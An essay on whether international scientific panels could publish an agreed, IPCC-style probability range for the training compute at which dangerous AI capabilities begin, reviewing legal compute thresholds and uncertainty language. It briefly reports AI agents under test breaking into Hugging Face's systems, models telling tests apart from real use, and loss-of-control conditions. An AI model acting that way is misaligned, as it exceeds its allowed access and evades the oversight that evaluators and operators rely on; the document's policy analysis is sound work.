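# Producing an internationally agreed estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin

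## The estimate in question and the panels that might produce it

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Some researchers and officials fear that a large enough run will produce a model that can do grave harm, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, or by acting on its own in ways its operators cannot stop. One proposed remedy is a treaty that forbids training runs above a certain size.

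Such a treaty needs a numerical limit on the size of training runs, and nobody knows what that limit should be. Climate negotiators have faced similar uncertainty, and they get help from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research for governments and state uncertain quantities as ranges with probabilities attached. An international panel could perhaps publish an agreed range for AI too. Governments might do better to set a limit without waiting for that range, or the size of the training run might be the wrong thing to estimate.

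### Training compute, and why caps use it

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law, is a hundred million billion billion operations, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. (Chip makers quote a speed, FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total.)

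For the usual kind of language model there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token. It then performs about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, for a total of six. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

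An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform about 10^15 operations a second and use 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work, they need about 70 days for a run of that size and about six months to reach 10^26 operations.

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, has drafted an agreement that sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Compute is attractive as a measure because developers have to settle it before training begins, when they choose the model's size, gather the data and book the chips. An inspector can also compare the declared total with the chips and electricity used. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated that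 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had another 15 per cent.

Capability, by contrast, can't be determined from a plan. Testers can look for it only once the model exists, and even then they may miss it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The UN panel adds that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. A treaty that capped capability directly could therefore detect a dangerous model only after a developer had built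 it.

So compute is used as a proxy for danger, and how well it works depends on how well anyone can estimate the amount of compute at which danger begins.

### What an onset estimate has to specify

Danger-onset compute is the smallest training compute at which someone can build a model with a named dangerous capability, given the methods of a stated date. Write it as C(k, t, e), where k is the capability, t the date of the methods, and e the amount of enhancement that people may add after training. An onset estimate is then a set of probabilities, one for each level of compute c:

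F(c) = P( C(k, t, e) ≤ c )

If F(10^25) is 0.1, there is a one in ten chance that 10^25 FLOP is already enough. The lower tail of the estimate covers small values of c, where danger would begin earlier than most people expect. The estimate has no definite meaning unless k, t and e are specified, and changing any of them can shift it a long way.

The estimate first needs a definition of the capability. "Helps to make a biological weapon" is too vague, since a model that adds little to a trained team's work might still get a beginner through the hardest steps. The definition has to specify the person, the task, and the amount of help that counts. Loss of control is even harder to define. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for its first thematic brief, describes it as people no longer being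 able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. In the release, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions under which people could lose control of a system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its environment stops it. Only the capability clearly increases with more compute. An onset estimate for loss of control would have to either make fixed assumptions about the goal and the environment or cover only the capability.

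The date matters because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will reach 10^25 in a little over two years. If it falls to a sixth each year, it will get there in about fifteen months. A treaty that adopted an undated estimate would therefore become laxer each year as methods improved.

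People also enhance a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it on special material, connecting it to search engines and laboratory software, or giving it more computing time to work through each question. The last two add nothing to training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in the initial run still helps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that evaluators therefore have to examine the whole deployed system, with its tools, environment and users. An onset estimate is harder to make when a model's weights (its trained parameters) are free to download. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and attach new tools, so the estimators have to guess what a determined stranger might add years later.

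A complete estimate might read, with invented numbers: "With methods published by December 2026, and with fine-tuning and tools costing up to a million dollars, there is a 66 per cent probability that the smallest training compute for a model that can guide a person without laboratory training through producing a named pathogen is between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP." This is clumsy, but shorter versions leave readers to fill in the gaps, and a government that wants a high cap will fill them differently from one that wants a low cap.

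### The thresholds now in law

Legislators have already written compute thresholds into law. These laws impose duties on developers who exceed the thresholds, but none of them forbids a training run.

| Measure | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks | In force |
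| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Duty to report training and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents, heavier for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
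| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, for large developers | Signed in December 2025 |

The European threshold was based on the models of its day. The Act's recitals treat training compute as one rough indicator of capability among others, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. In its public explanation, the Commission said that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that the capabilities of such models were not yet well enough understood. That is a respectable reason for caution, but a threshold justified by how little people understood these models is hardly an estimate of where danger begins.

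President Biden's order set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the largest model then known, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the reporting duty would fall on the next generation of models. The order contains no derivation of the figure. It made the thresholds provisional and left the Commerce Department to replace them with better technical conditions. Legislators in California and New York kept 10^26. California's law, SB 53, also has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year from 2027.

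None of the four thresholds rests on an onset estimate. The lower threshold for biological models in the revoked order comes closest because it targets a particular kind of danger, but no published calculation connects 10^23 operations with anything such a model could do. Lawmakers set these thresholds around the largest models of the time, which is a sensible way to decide who should report. A misplaced reporting threshold leads to unnecessary paperwork or missing reports, whereas a misplaced cap would forbid useful models or permit a catastrophic one. Setting a cap just above the latest large model gives no protection against permitting a catastrophic one.

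### The International AI Safety Report

Two international panels could plausibly produce the estimate. The older one came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award. It published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

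Governments take part in the report but hold no veto. Bengio and colleagues write that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which "provided technical feedback only". Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then reads a consolidated draft, alongside senior researchers and reviewers from civil society and industry. In 2026 the industry reviewers included five companies whose training runs a cap might limit: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writing team of more than 30 people decides which comments to adopt and has full discretion over the content, while Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

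An onset estimate would not break that last rule, because stating the probability that 10^26 FLOP suffices for a given capability only describes the world. The recommendation comes when someone picks a cap. The difficulty is getting governments to agree to the estimate. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government behind the project. A range published there would be the writers' range, and a government that disliked it could truthfully say it had never accepted it. The United States, where most of the largest AI clusters are located, could say this even more easily, because it is not on the edition's list of nominating countries, which includes China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

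In other respects the arrangement suits the task. The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, with chapters on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the capabilities to expect by 2030. The team can also publish quickly, as an estimate that goes stale within months requires. Between the first two reports, it released two short "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk, the other on safeguards.

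### The UN's scientific panel

The younger body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026), writing for the United Nations' information centre in Washington, traces it to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had concluded that international talks needed a common factual basis. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and voted in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members, whose terms end in February 2029. All members serve in a personal capacity, and they include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio is co-chair of this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

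Neither governments nor the UN have to approve what the panel writes, and UN staff support the scientific work without directing it. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the developing countries wanted governments to keep a limited link to the panel, with some administrative guidance and a larger part in nominating experts. The richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, though four of the panel's forty members hold their main post at a large American technology company.

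The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. It does not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides them. This leaves the panel's standard of agreement rather loose. A disclaimer in the preliminary report describes "a broad consensus among its members", adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". This describes the members' agreement on one document and sets no required majority or procedure for dissent. That may do little harm for most findings. But suppose that thirty members put danger-onset compute near 10^27 FLOP and ten put it near 10^25. It would matter a great deal to a treaty whether the lower estimate appeared in the published range, in a footnote or nowhere.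 The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus, so it could publish both estimates.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It announced then that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel reports every year, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. Between annual reports, it can also issue thematic briefs on pressing matters, which go through less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

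The first brief, in September 2026, dealt with an incident from that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the choice of case, the framing, the proposed solution and what they call the panel's "structural opacity". They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about the model. Their complaint is also relevant to an onset estimate, because if much of the danger lies in how companies run their systems, a figure for training compute will describe only part of it.

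Two limits on the panel's work matter more here. The resolution confines the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain, which the panel takes to exclude malicious military use of chemical and biological technologies as well as autonomous weapons. That leaves misuse by private persons and groups, about which the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel writes that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, yet the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentional pandemic "remain poorly understood". The panel therefore cannot fully assess the danger that people most often cite in favour of a cap. Better evidence could allow firmer conclusions about private misuse, but extending the mandate to military use would need a new decision by the General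 Assembly. Until then, an onset estimate from this panel could cover a lone novice or a terrorist group but not a state's weapons laboratory.

The two panels also wouldn't check each other very well. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. If both panels arrived at the same range, their agreement would be weaker evidence than two independent findings.

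### How the panels have expressed uncertainty so far

IPCC reports use calibrated language, in which "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The UN panel's preliminary report has no such scale. The panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency. Readers have to guess how strong these claims are; "may" could mean a probability of one per cent or of forty. The closest the report comes to grading its evidence is a list at the end of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

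Bengio and colleagues treat the pace of progress similarly. In their executive summary, they say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at the present rate, or accelerate dramatically, but they assign no probabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that, as a change for 2026, they use new work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers numerical forecasts, to offer policymakers more specific scenarios. Still, the opening list of developments since 2025 does not link any dangerous capability to an amount of training compute. For biological weapons, it reports that tests could not rule out the danger. A treaty negotiator can learn from this that some models may already be past the line, but not where the line is.

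The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deliberately does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, as the page introducing it specifies. In the press release, the panel cautions that this uncertainty is not evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

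The panel does report numerical forecasts on other subjects. On the economy, the preliminary report contains forecasts of what AI will add to productivity or output, from under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and practised forecasters. Their median forecast for the United States is productivity growth of about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. The panel notes that most of the disagreement lies within each scenario, so the experts differ less over how fast AI will advance than over how labour markets will absorb it. An onset estimate would need much the same treatment, with a defined quantity, conditions stated in advance, and a spread that readers can inspect. The panel took its economic figures from existing work by others,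 and it reports no comparable survey on the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin.

The panel's plans do not include an onset estimate either. The subjects it names for future briefs include the environment, child safety, space, courts and financial markets. The list is open, however, and the panel writes that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so a group of governments that wanted an estimate could ask for one at the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

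## The case for a likelihood range in the style of the IPCC

If governments asked at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 for an estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin, the obvious answer would be a range with a probability attached, worded the way IPCC authors word their findings on warming. There is a good case for publishing such a range, but it is less clear whether scientists could honestly provide one today. The IPCC's instructions to its authors offer a fairly exact way to find out.

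### What negotiators would gain

Two governments negotiating a cap without an agreed estimate might propose different limits, one 10^25 FLOP and the other 10^27. They may disagree about the facts, because the first thinks 10^25 FLOP could be enough for a dangerous model and the second doubts it. Or they may agree on the facts but differ over how much risk to accept for more capable models. These disagreements are hard to tell apart in a negotiation, and neither delegation has much reason to reveal which one it is having. With a published range, a delegation that wanted the higher cap would have to either dispute the range or admit to accepting the risk that goes with it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its preliminary report to the Geneva meeting as "a common scientific starting point for discussion". An onset range would give negotiators a similar starting point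 for the one number a cap depends on.

Numerical likelihoods also let readers see disagreements that words can hide. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Both groups could have signed a statement that AI "may" cause such a catastrophe, and a reader would have thought they agreed.

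A likelihood range also makes complaints about tone easier to answer. When the interim edition of Bengio's safety report came out in May 2024, its Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the language "could create the impression that the outlook for humanity is bleak" whatever anyone did. Objections like that are hard to act on. If the report gave a range, a critic could argue that the panel had put 30 per cent where the evidence supports 10, and the panel could reply.

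A numerical estimate also lets readers tell whether a revision reflects new evidence, which they can't do with a phrase like "grows significantly". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a field moving so fast that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". Suppose a panel puts the median of its estimate, the value it thinks equally likely to be too high or too low, at 10^26.5 FLOP, and estimates that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. A year later the median should have fallen to about 10^26 even if nobody has changed their mind. If the next report puts it at 10^25.5, the panel has learnt something that worried it, and readers can ask what.

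The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide, but by the time it exists it might be too late to act. A range helps with part of this problem because scientists can publish it while the evidence is still poor, and its width will indicate how poor the evidence is.

### Who wants an IPCC for AI

The international reports have been compared with climate assessments since they began. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin credited the IPCC with "laying down a baseline of scientific facts for global discussions", and saw the 2024 interim report as an attempt to copy it. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke argues that work on climate and biodiversity shows panels like the IPCC can galvanise collective action when they balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility. Institutions that lose this balance, Oweke writes,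 "lose authority and wither".

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the University of Oxford, is the proposal nearest to an onset estimate. Before the UN settled its panel's design, Morse and colleagues suggested a working group on capabilities and risks that would agree on a definition of risk, covering malicious use, loss of control and malfunction, and "provide possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". They wanted the annual report to include every credible position on a question, partly because the spread of positions would inform readers about the underlying uncertainty. But they rejected the IPCC's procedure, in which governments decide by consensus, because they thought it a poor fit for a panel reporting every year. They preferred a council of 40 states that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority, with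 a footnote for any state that dissented.

A panel could therefore adopt the IPCC's scales without its line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must accept each sentence of a summary. Some people in AI safety research would borrow only the probability words, since climate scientists have used and refined them for decades in an equally controversial field. One difficulty is that the lowest term on the standard scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1 per cent down to zero. A one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe is very different from a one-in-a-million chance, so a panel would have to give the number.

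A vocabulary is of little use without a rule for deciding when scientists know enough to apply it, and the IPCC has such a rule.

### How IPCC authors grade what they know

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method in four pages. The note grew out of a small meeting near Stanford in July 2010. One goal, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), was to improve "the distinction and transition between different metrics". The previous guidance gave numerical odds for both confidence and likelihood, so authors had two probability scales. The 2010 note keeps the numbers for likelihood only.

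A team of authors first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. The team then separately grades agreement as low, medium or high. A single excellent experiment that half the field disputes would score well on evidence but badly on agreement.

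The team uses the two grades to judge its confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow different teams to reach different levels from the same pair of grades, provided that confidence rises with evidence and agreement. They stress that confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80 per cent or any other figure. They reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and the team must then explain why it is presenting the finding. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only the two grades, without a confidence level.

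If the evidence is good enough to put a number on the uncertainty, the team can use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100 per cent), "more likely than not" (above 50 per cent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 per cent). When a team has enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that it give the probabilities or the whole distribution instead of a word. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. That rule would matter for AI, where an expert with no idea can easily answer "fifty-fifty".

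Each finding must have a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, how the team combined different lines of it, and what the team assumed. A government that doubted an onset estimate could trace it back to particular trials and assumptions and dispute those. In its brief on the Hugging Face incident, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows some of the same discipline by separating what the incident demonstrated from where such behaviour might lead.

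According to the note, groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so each member might write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Estimates also tend to stay too close to earlier published values. This is a risk for danger-onset compute because anyone estimating it would already have in mind the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, neither of which is based on an onset estimate.

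### How precise a statement the evidence allows

The note ends with six ordered criteria, A to F, for matching the precision of a statement to what its authors can establish.

| Criterion | What the authors can establish | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or hard to measure | Grades of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
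| B | Its sign, but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two grades |
| C | Its order of magnitude | The same, with the assumptions stated |
| D | A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, in which confidence should be high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with the same confidence as in E and figures for the tails where possible |

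The amount of compute at which danger begins is ambiguous unless a capability, a date and a limit on enhancement are specified. Without them, it can be placed no higher than category A. Loss of control stays in category A even with those details, because it also depends on the system's goal and environment.

A well-specified biological capability does better. Scientists can defend the claims that larger runs tend to bring the capability closer and that better methods lower the compute it takes. These are claims about direction, which is roughly what criterion B requires. An order of magnitude is harder to defend. The IPCC's earlier guidance (2005) attached a test to criterion C, that the order of magnitude should hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions. Figures that Gilbert + Tobin took from the 2024 interim report show how hard this test is to pass. The computation needed for a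 fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of eight in two years. Methods applied after training often improved a model's score on a given test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and sometimes as much as a twentyfold one. Two assumptions that reasonable people could set differently can therefore shift the estimate by a factor of 160 (eight times twenty), or more than two orders of magnitude.

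Fixing the date and the permitted enhancement resolves this in theory, but the estimators still have to know what the best combination of existing methods could achieve, and nobody has tried most of the combinations.

Tests of finished models mostly provide upper limits on danger-onset compute. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP passes a well-designed test of the capability, danger-onset compute is at or below 10^25 FLOP. A failure proves rather little, because someone with different training data or better fine-tuning might have succeeded with the same compute. The lower tail, which a cap depends on, therefore rests much more on judgement. A panel might well reach C for an upper limit long before it could do so for the onset itself.

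Criterion D permits a range based on expert judgement, and F mentions formal surveys of expert views, so a panel could poll fifty specialists and have a distribution within weeks. The result would have the form of a D or F finding but add nothing to what was already known about the models. The restrictions on confidence are meant to prevent this. E and F require high confidence, and no confidence level is assigned when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Agreement has been low on the matters that an onset estimate depends on. In 2024, some of the interim report's experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most probable course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely, and the 2026 edition left the question open.

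On a strict reading of the guidance, present evidence supports A for loss of control and B for a well-specified biological capability, with C perhaps possible for an upper limit. A panel that followed this reading would not publish a likelihood range this year, but it could publish survey results as a record of what experts believe. Negotiators would find that record useful as long as nobody mistook it for a measurement.

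To get from B to C, researchers could train models of several sizes with the same recipe, then measure how much each one helps real beginners with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. They could extrapolate from the results only if the help grew gradually with model size. The interim report cited many cases of abilities that appeared at a certain scale, sometimes abruptly, but also newer studies in which finer measurements made the growth look gradual and predictable. Reaching D would require separate lines of work, such as extrapolation, trials with people and surveys, to produce roughly the same estimate. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute the tested models had used. The most persuasive evidence for E or F would be a panel that had correctly predicted, several times in a row, what the next generation of models could do at a given compute.

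### An invented finding, and the trap in it

Suppose all that work had succeeded. Every number in the following example is invented. The capability is guiding a person without laboratory training through producing a named pathogen, and the panel believes that the logarithm of the onset compute follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

log10 C ~ Normal(median 26.5, standard deviation 1.5)

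The bell curve is plotted over the exponent (the base-10 logarithm), so it is centred on 10^26.5 FLOP, and the panel considers this median as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. A central 66 per cent range leaves out 17 per cent of the probability at each end. Its ends lie 0.954 standard deviations from the median, at exponents of 26.5 ± 1.4, or about 10^25.1 to 10^27.9 FLOP. The ends of a central 90 per cent range lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median, at about 10^24.0 and 10^29.0 FLOP.

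In IPCC style the panel might write:

> With methods published by December 2026 and up to a million dollars spent on fine-tuning and tools, the smallest training compute for a model with this capability is *likely* between 10^25.1 and 10^27.9 FLOP, and *very likely* between 10^24.0 and 10^29.0 FLOP (high confidence).

A delegate in a hurry might take the lower end of the first range as the point where danger starts and propose a cap of 10^25.1. In the invented distribution, there is a 17 per cent chance that this cap is already too high. The delegate cannot work out that figure from the word "likely", which means only that at least 66 per cent of the probability lies inside the range. The chance that the cap is too high could be anywhere from zero, if all the remaining probability lies above the range, to 34 per cent, if it all lies below. Climate negotiators face the same ambiguity, but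 they do not usually choose a single number at the edge of the range.

A government choosing a cap needs to know the probability that danger-onset compute lies at or below it, because that is the probability that the treaty would still permit someone to build the dangerous model. (The chance of an actual catastrophe is lower, since somebody must also build the model and misuse it.) The invented distribution gives these values:

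| Cap | Probability that the cap is enough for the dangerous model | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5% | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16% | Unlikely |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37% | About as likely as not |
| 10^27 FLOP | 63% | About as likely as not |

The verbal terms are too coarse for this purpose. A cap of 10^26 and a cap of 10^27 get the same phrase, though the second is far more dangerous, and "unlikely" would cover a 2 per cent risk as well as a 30 per cent one. Readers often misjudge the terms besides. So a panel serving a cap should add a second sentence:

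> The probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough is about 5 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for 10^25 FLOP and about 37 per cent for 10^26 FLOP.

The IPCC's guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, encourages authors to report the tails of important quantities, because unlikely outcomes can have large and irreversible effects. It also suggests stating a chance both ways round, since people react differently to a 10 per cent chance of dying and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The panel could add that there is an 84 per cent chance that 10^25 FLOP is not enough.

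If the panel states a tail probability, it will also have to defend it, which will be uncomfortable. Increasing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 would raise the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough from 5 per cent to 11 without moving the median. Experts who agree on the median can easily differ that much about the standard deviation.

### What "confidence" adds to "likelihood"

The invented finding ends with "high confidence" because "likely" expresses the panel's uncertainty without showing how strong its evidence is. Two panels might publish the same range with the same probability, one after dozens of controlled trials and the other after a survey. A negotiator should expect the survey-based range to move more as evidence comes in, and should want an earlier review date for any cap that relies on it.

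Philosophers have tried to define the exact relation between the confidence and likelihood scales, but they disagree about it. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend a scheme they had proposed some years earlier. A panel collects the probability distributions it takes seriously and sorts them by plausibility. The most plausible ones form a small set, and adding each further tier makes a larger set. To report a probability at a given level of confidence, the panel gives the lowest and highest values in the matching set. For example, the small set might put the chance that 10^25 FLOP is enough at 12 to 18 per cent, with medium confidence, while the larger set might put it at 5 to 35 per cent, with high confidence. Both statements hold at once, and the panel can report the wider range if it wants more confidence.

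*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical comment on the scheme, asks what these probabilities represent. They might be objective chances, like those of a fair die, in which case confidence would express how strongly the authors believe that the true distribution is in the set. This interpretation is coherent, but it misdescribes climate science, where the spread between distributions comes mostly from incomplete knowledge. It would misdescribe danger-onset compute even more plainly, because once the capability, the date and the enhancement are fixed, there is a single unknown number and chance plays no part.

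Alternatively, the probabilities are the authors' own degrees of belief. The critic objects that all the distributions then rest on the same evidence, so confidence cannot measure how much evidence supports each one, and nobody has found a principled way to rank them. Taking distributions from separate published studies would not help either, because each reflects only part of the evidence. On the Bayesian view, which treats probabilities as beliefs that people update as evidence arrives, the right course is to combine all the evidence into one distribution.

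Bradley and colleagues reply that the critic has misunderstood them. They never committed to one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in their Sixth Assessment Report anyway. Bradley and colleagues blame the resistance to trading precision for confidence on "an overzealous Bayesianism inapt for the IPCC context".

The critic seems right that any ranking of distributions for an onset estimate would be rather arbitrary at present. But the trade-off is worth keeping, particularly for the lower tail. A panel that had to settle on one curve would print 5 per cent for 10^24 FLOP and hide that a slightly wider curve gives 11. Giving a range of 2 to 15 per cent would be less elegant but more honest. Mastrandrea and Field have themselves since joined a proposal that, according to the critic, eliminates the confidence scale. That would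 simplify the reports, but it would also make a range based on a survey look as solid as one based on trials.

Likelihood is nearly as hard to interpret. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces some of the IPCC's likelihoods back to the studies behind them. Some came from classical statistics, which measures how often a method would go wrong in the long run, and others from Bayesian methods. Sometimes the IPCC blended the two. For the warming that humans caused up to 2010–2019, it had three studies with 90 per cent ranges of 0.89–1.17, 0.92–1.30 and 0.94–1.22°C. At least one was Bayesian and at least one classical. The IPCC took the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

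Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, by whatever method the authors judge best. It is neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief, and decision makers should not use it in a calculation without extreme care. This is a problem for a treaty, because choosing a cap is that sort of calculation. An onset estimate would probably mix methods in the same way. The panel would do better to state that its probabilities are its members' considered degrees of belief. That would be a bigger job than summarising other people's results, as Dethier points out about the IPCC.

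The range in the warming example is called "likely", although a 90 per cent range would ordinarily count as "very likely". IPCC authors regularly downgrade such results by a step to allow for uncertainties that the studies left out. In an onset estimate, this could do harm, because it would raise the probability left outside the range from at most 10 per cent to as much as 34, without indicating how much of that lay on the dangerous side. Dethier sensibly suggests that authors should change the likelihood if they know which way the missing factor would push the result, and qualify it with a confidence level if they don't. The factors that an onset estimate tends to miss, such as unpublished methods and untried enhancements, can only lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. A panel that suspected it had missed some should therefore move its whole range down, rather than just attach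 "medium confidence" to the old one.

Lohn would go further and stop asking for a single probability where ignorance outweighs randomness. In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the degree of Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between the two figures is a measure of ignorance, which is lost in a single probability estimate of 1/3 based on the visible faces.

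Lohn records such judgements as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who claims to know a great deal and one who knows almost nothing could both state a probability of 0.25, but the first might record 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the second 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. As an invented example, the numbers for the claim that 10^25 FLOP is enough for the pathogen capability might be 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, which would make Belief 5 per cent and Plausibility 65 per cent.

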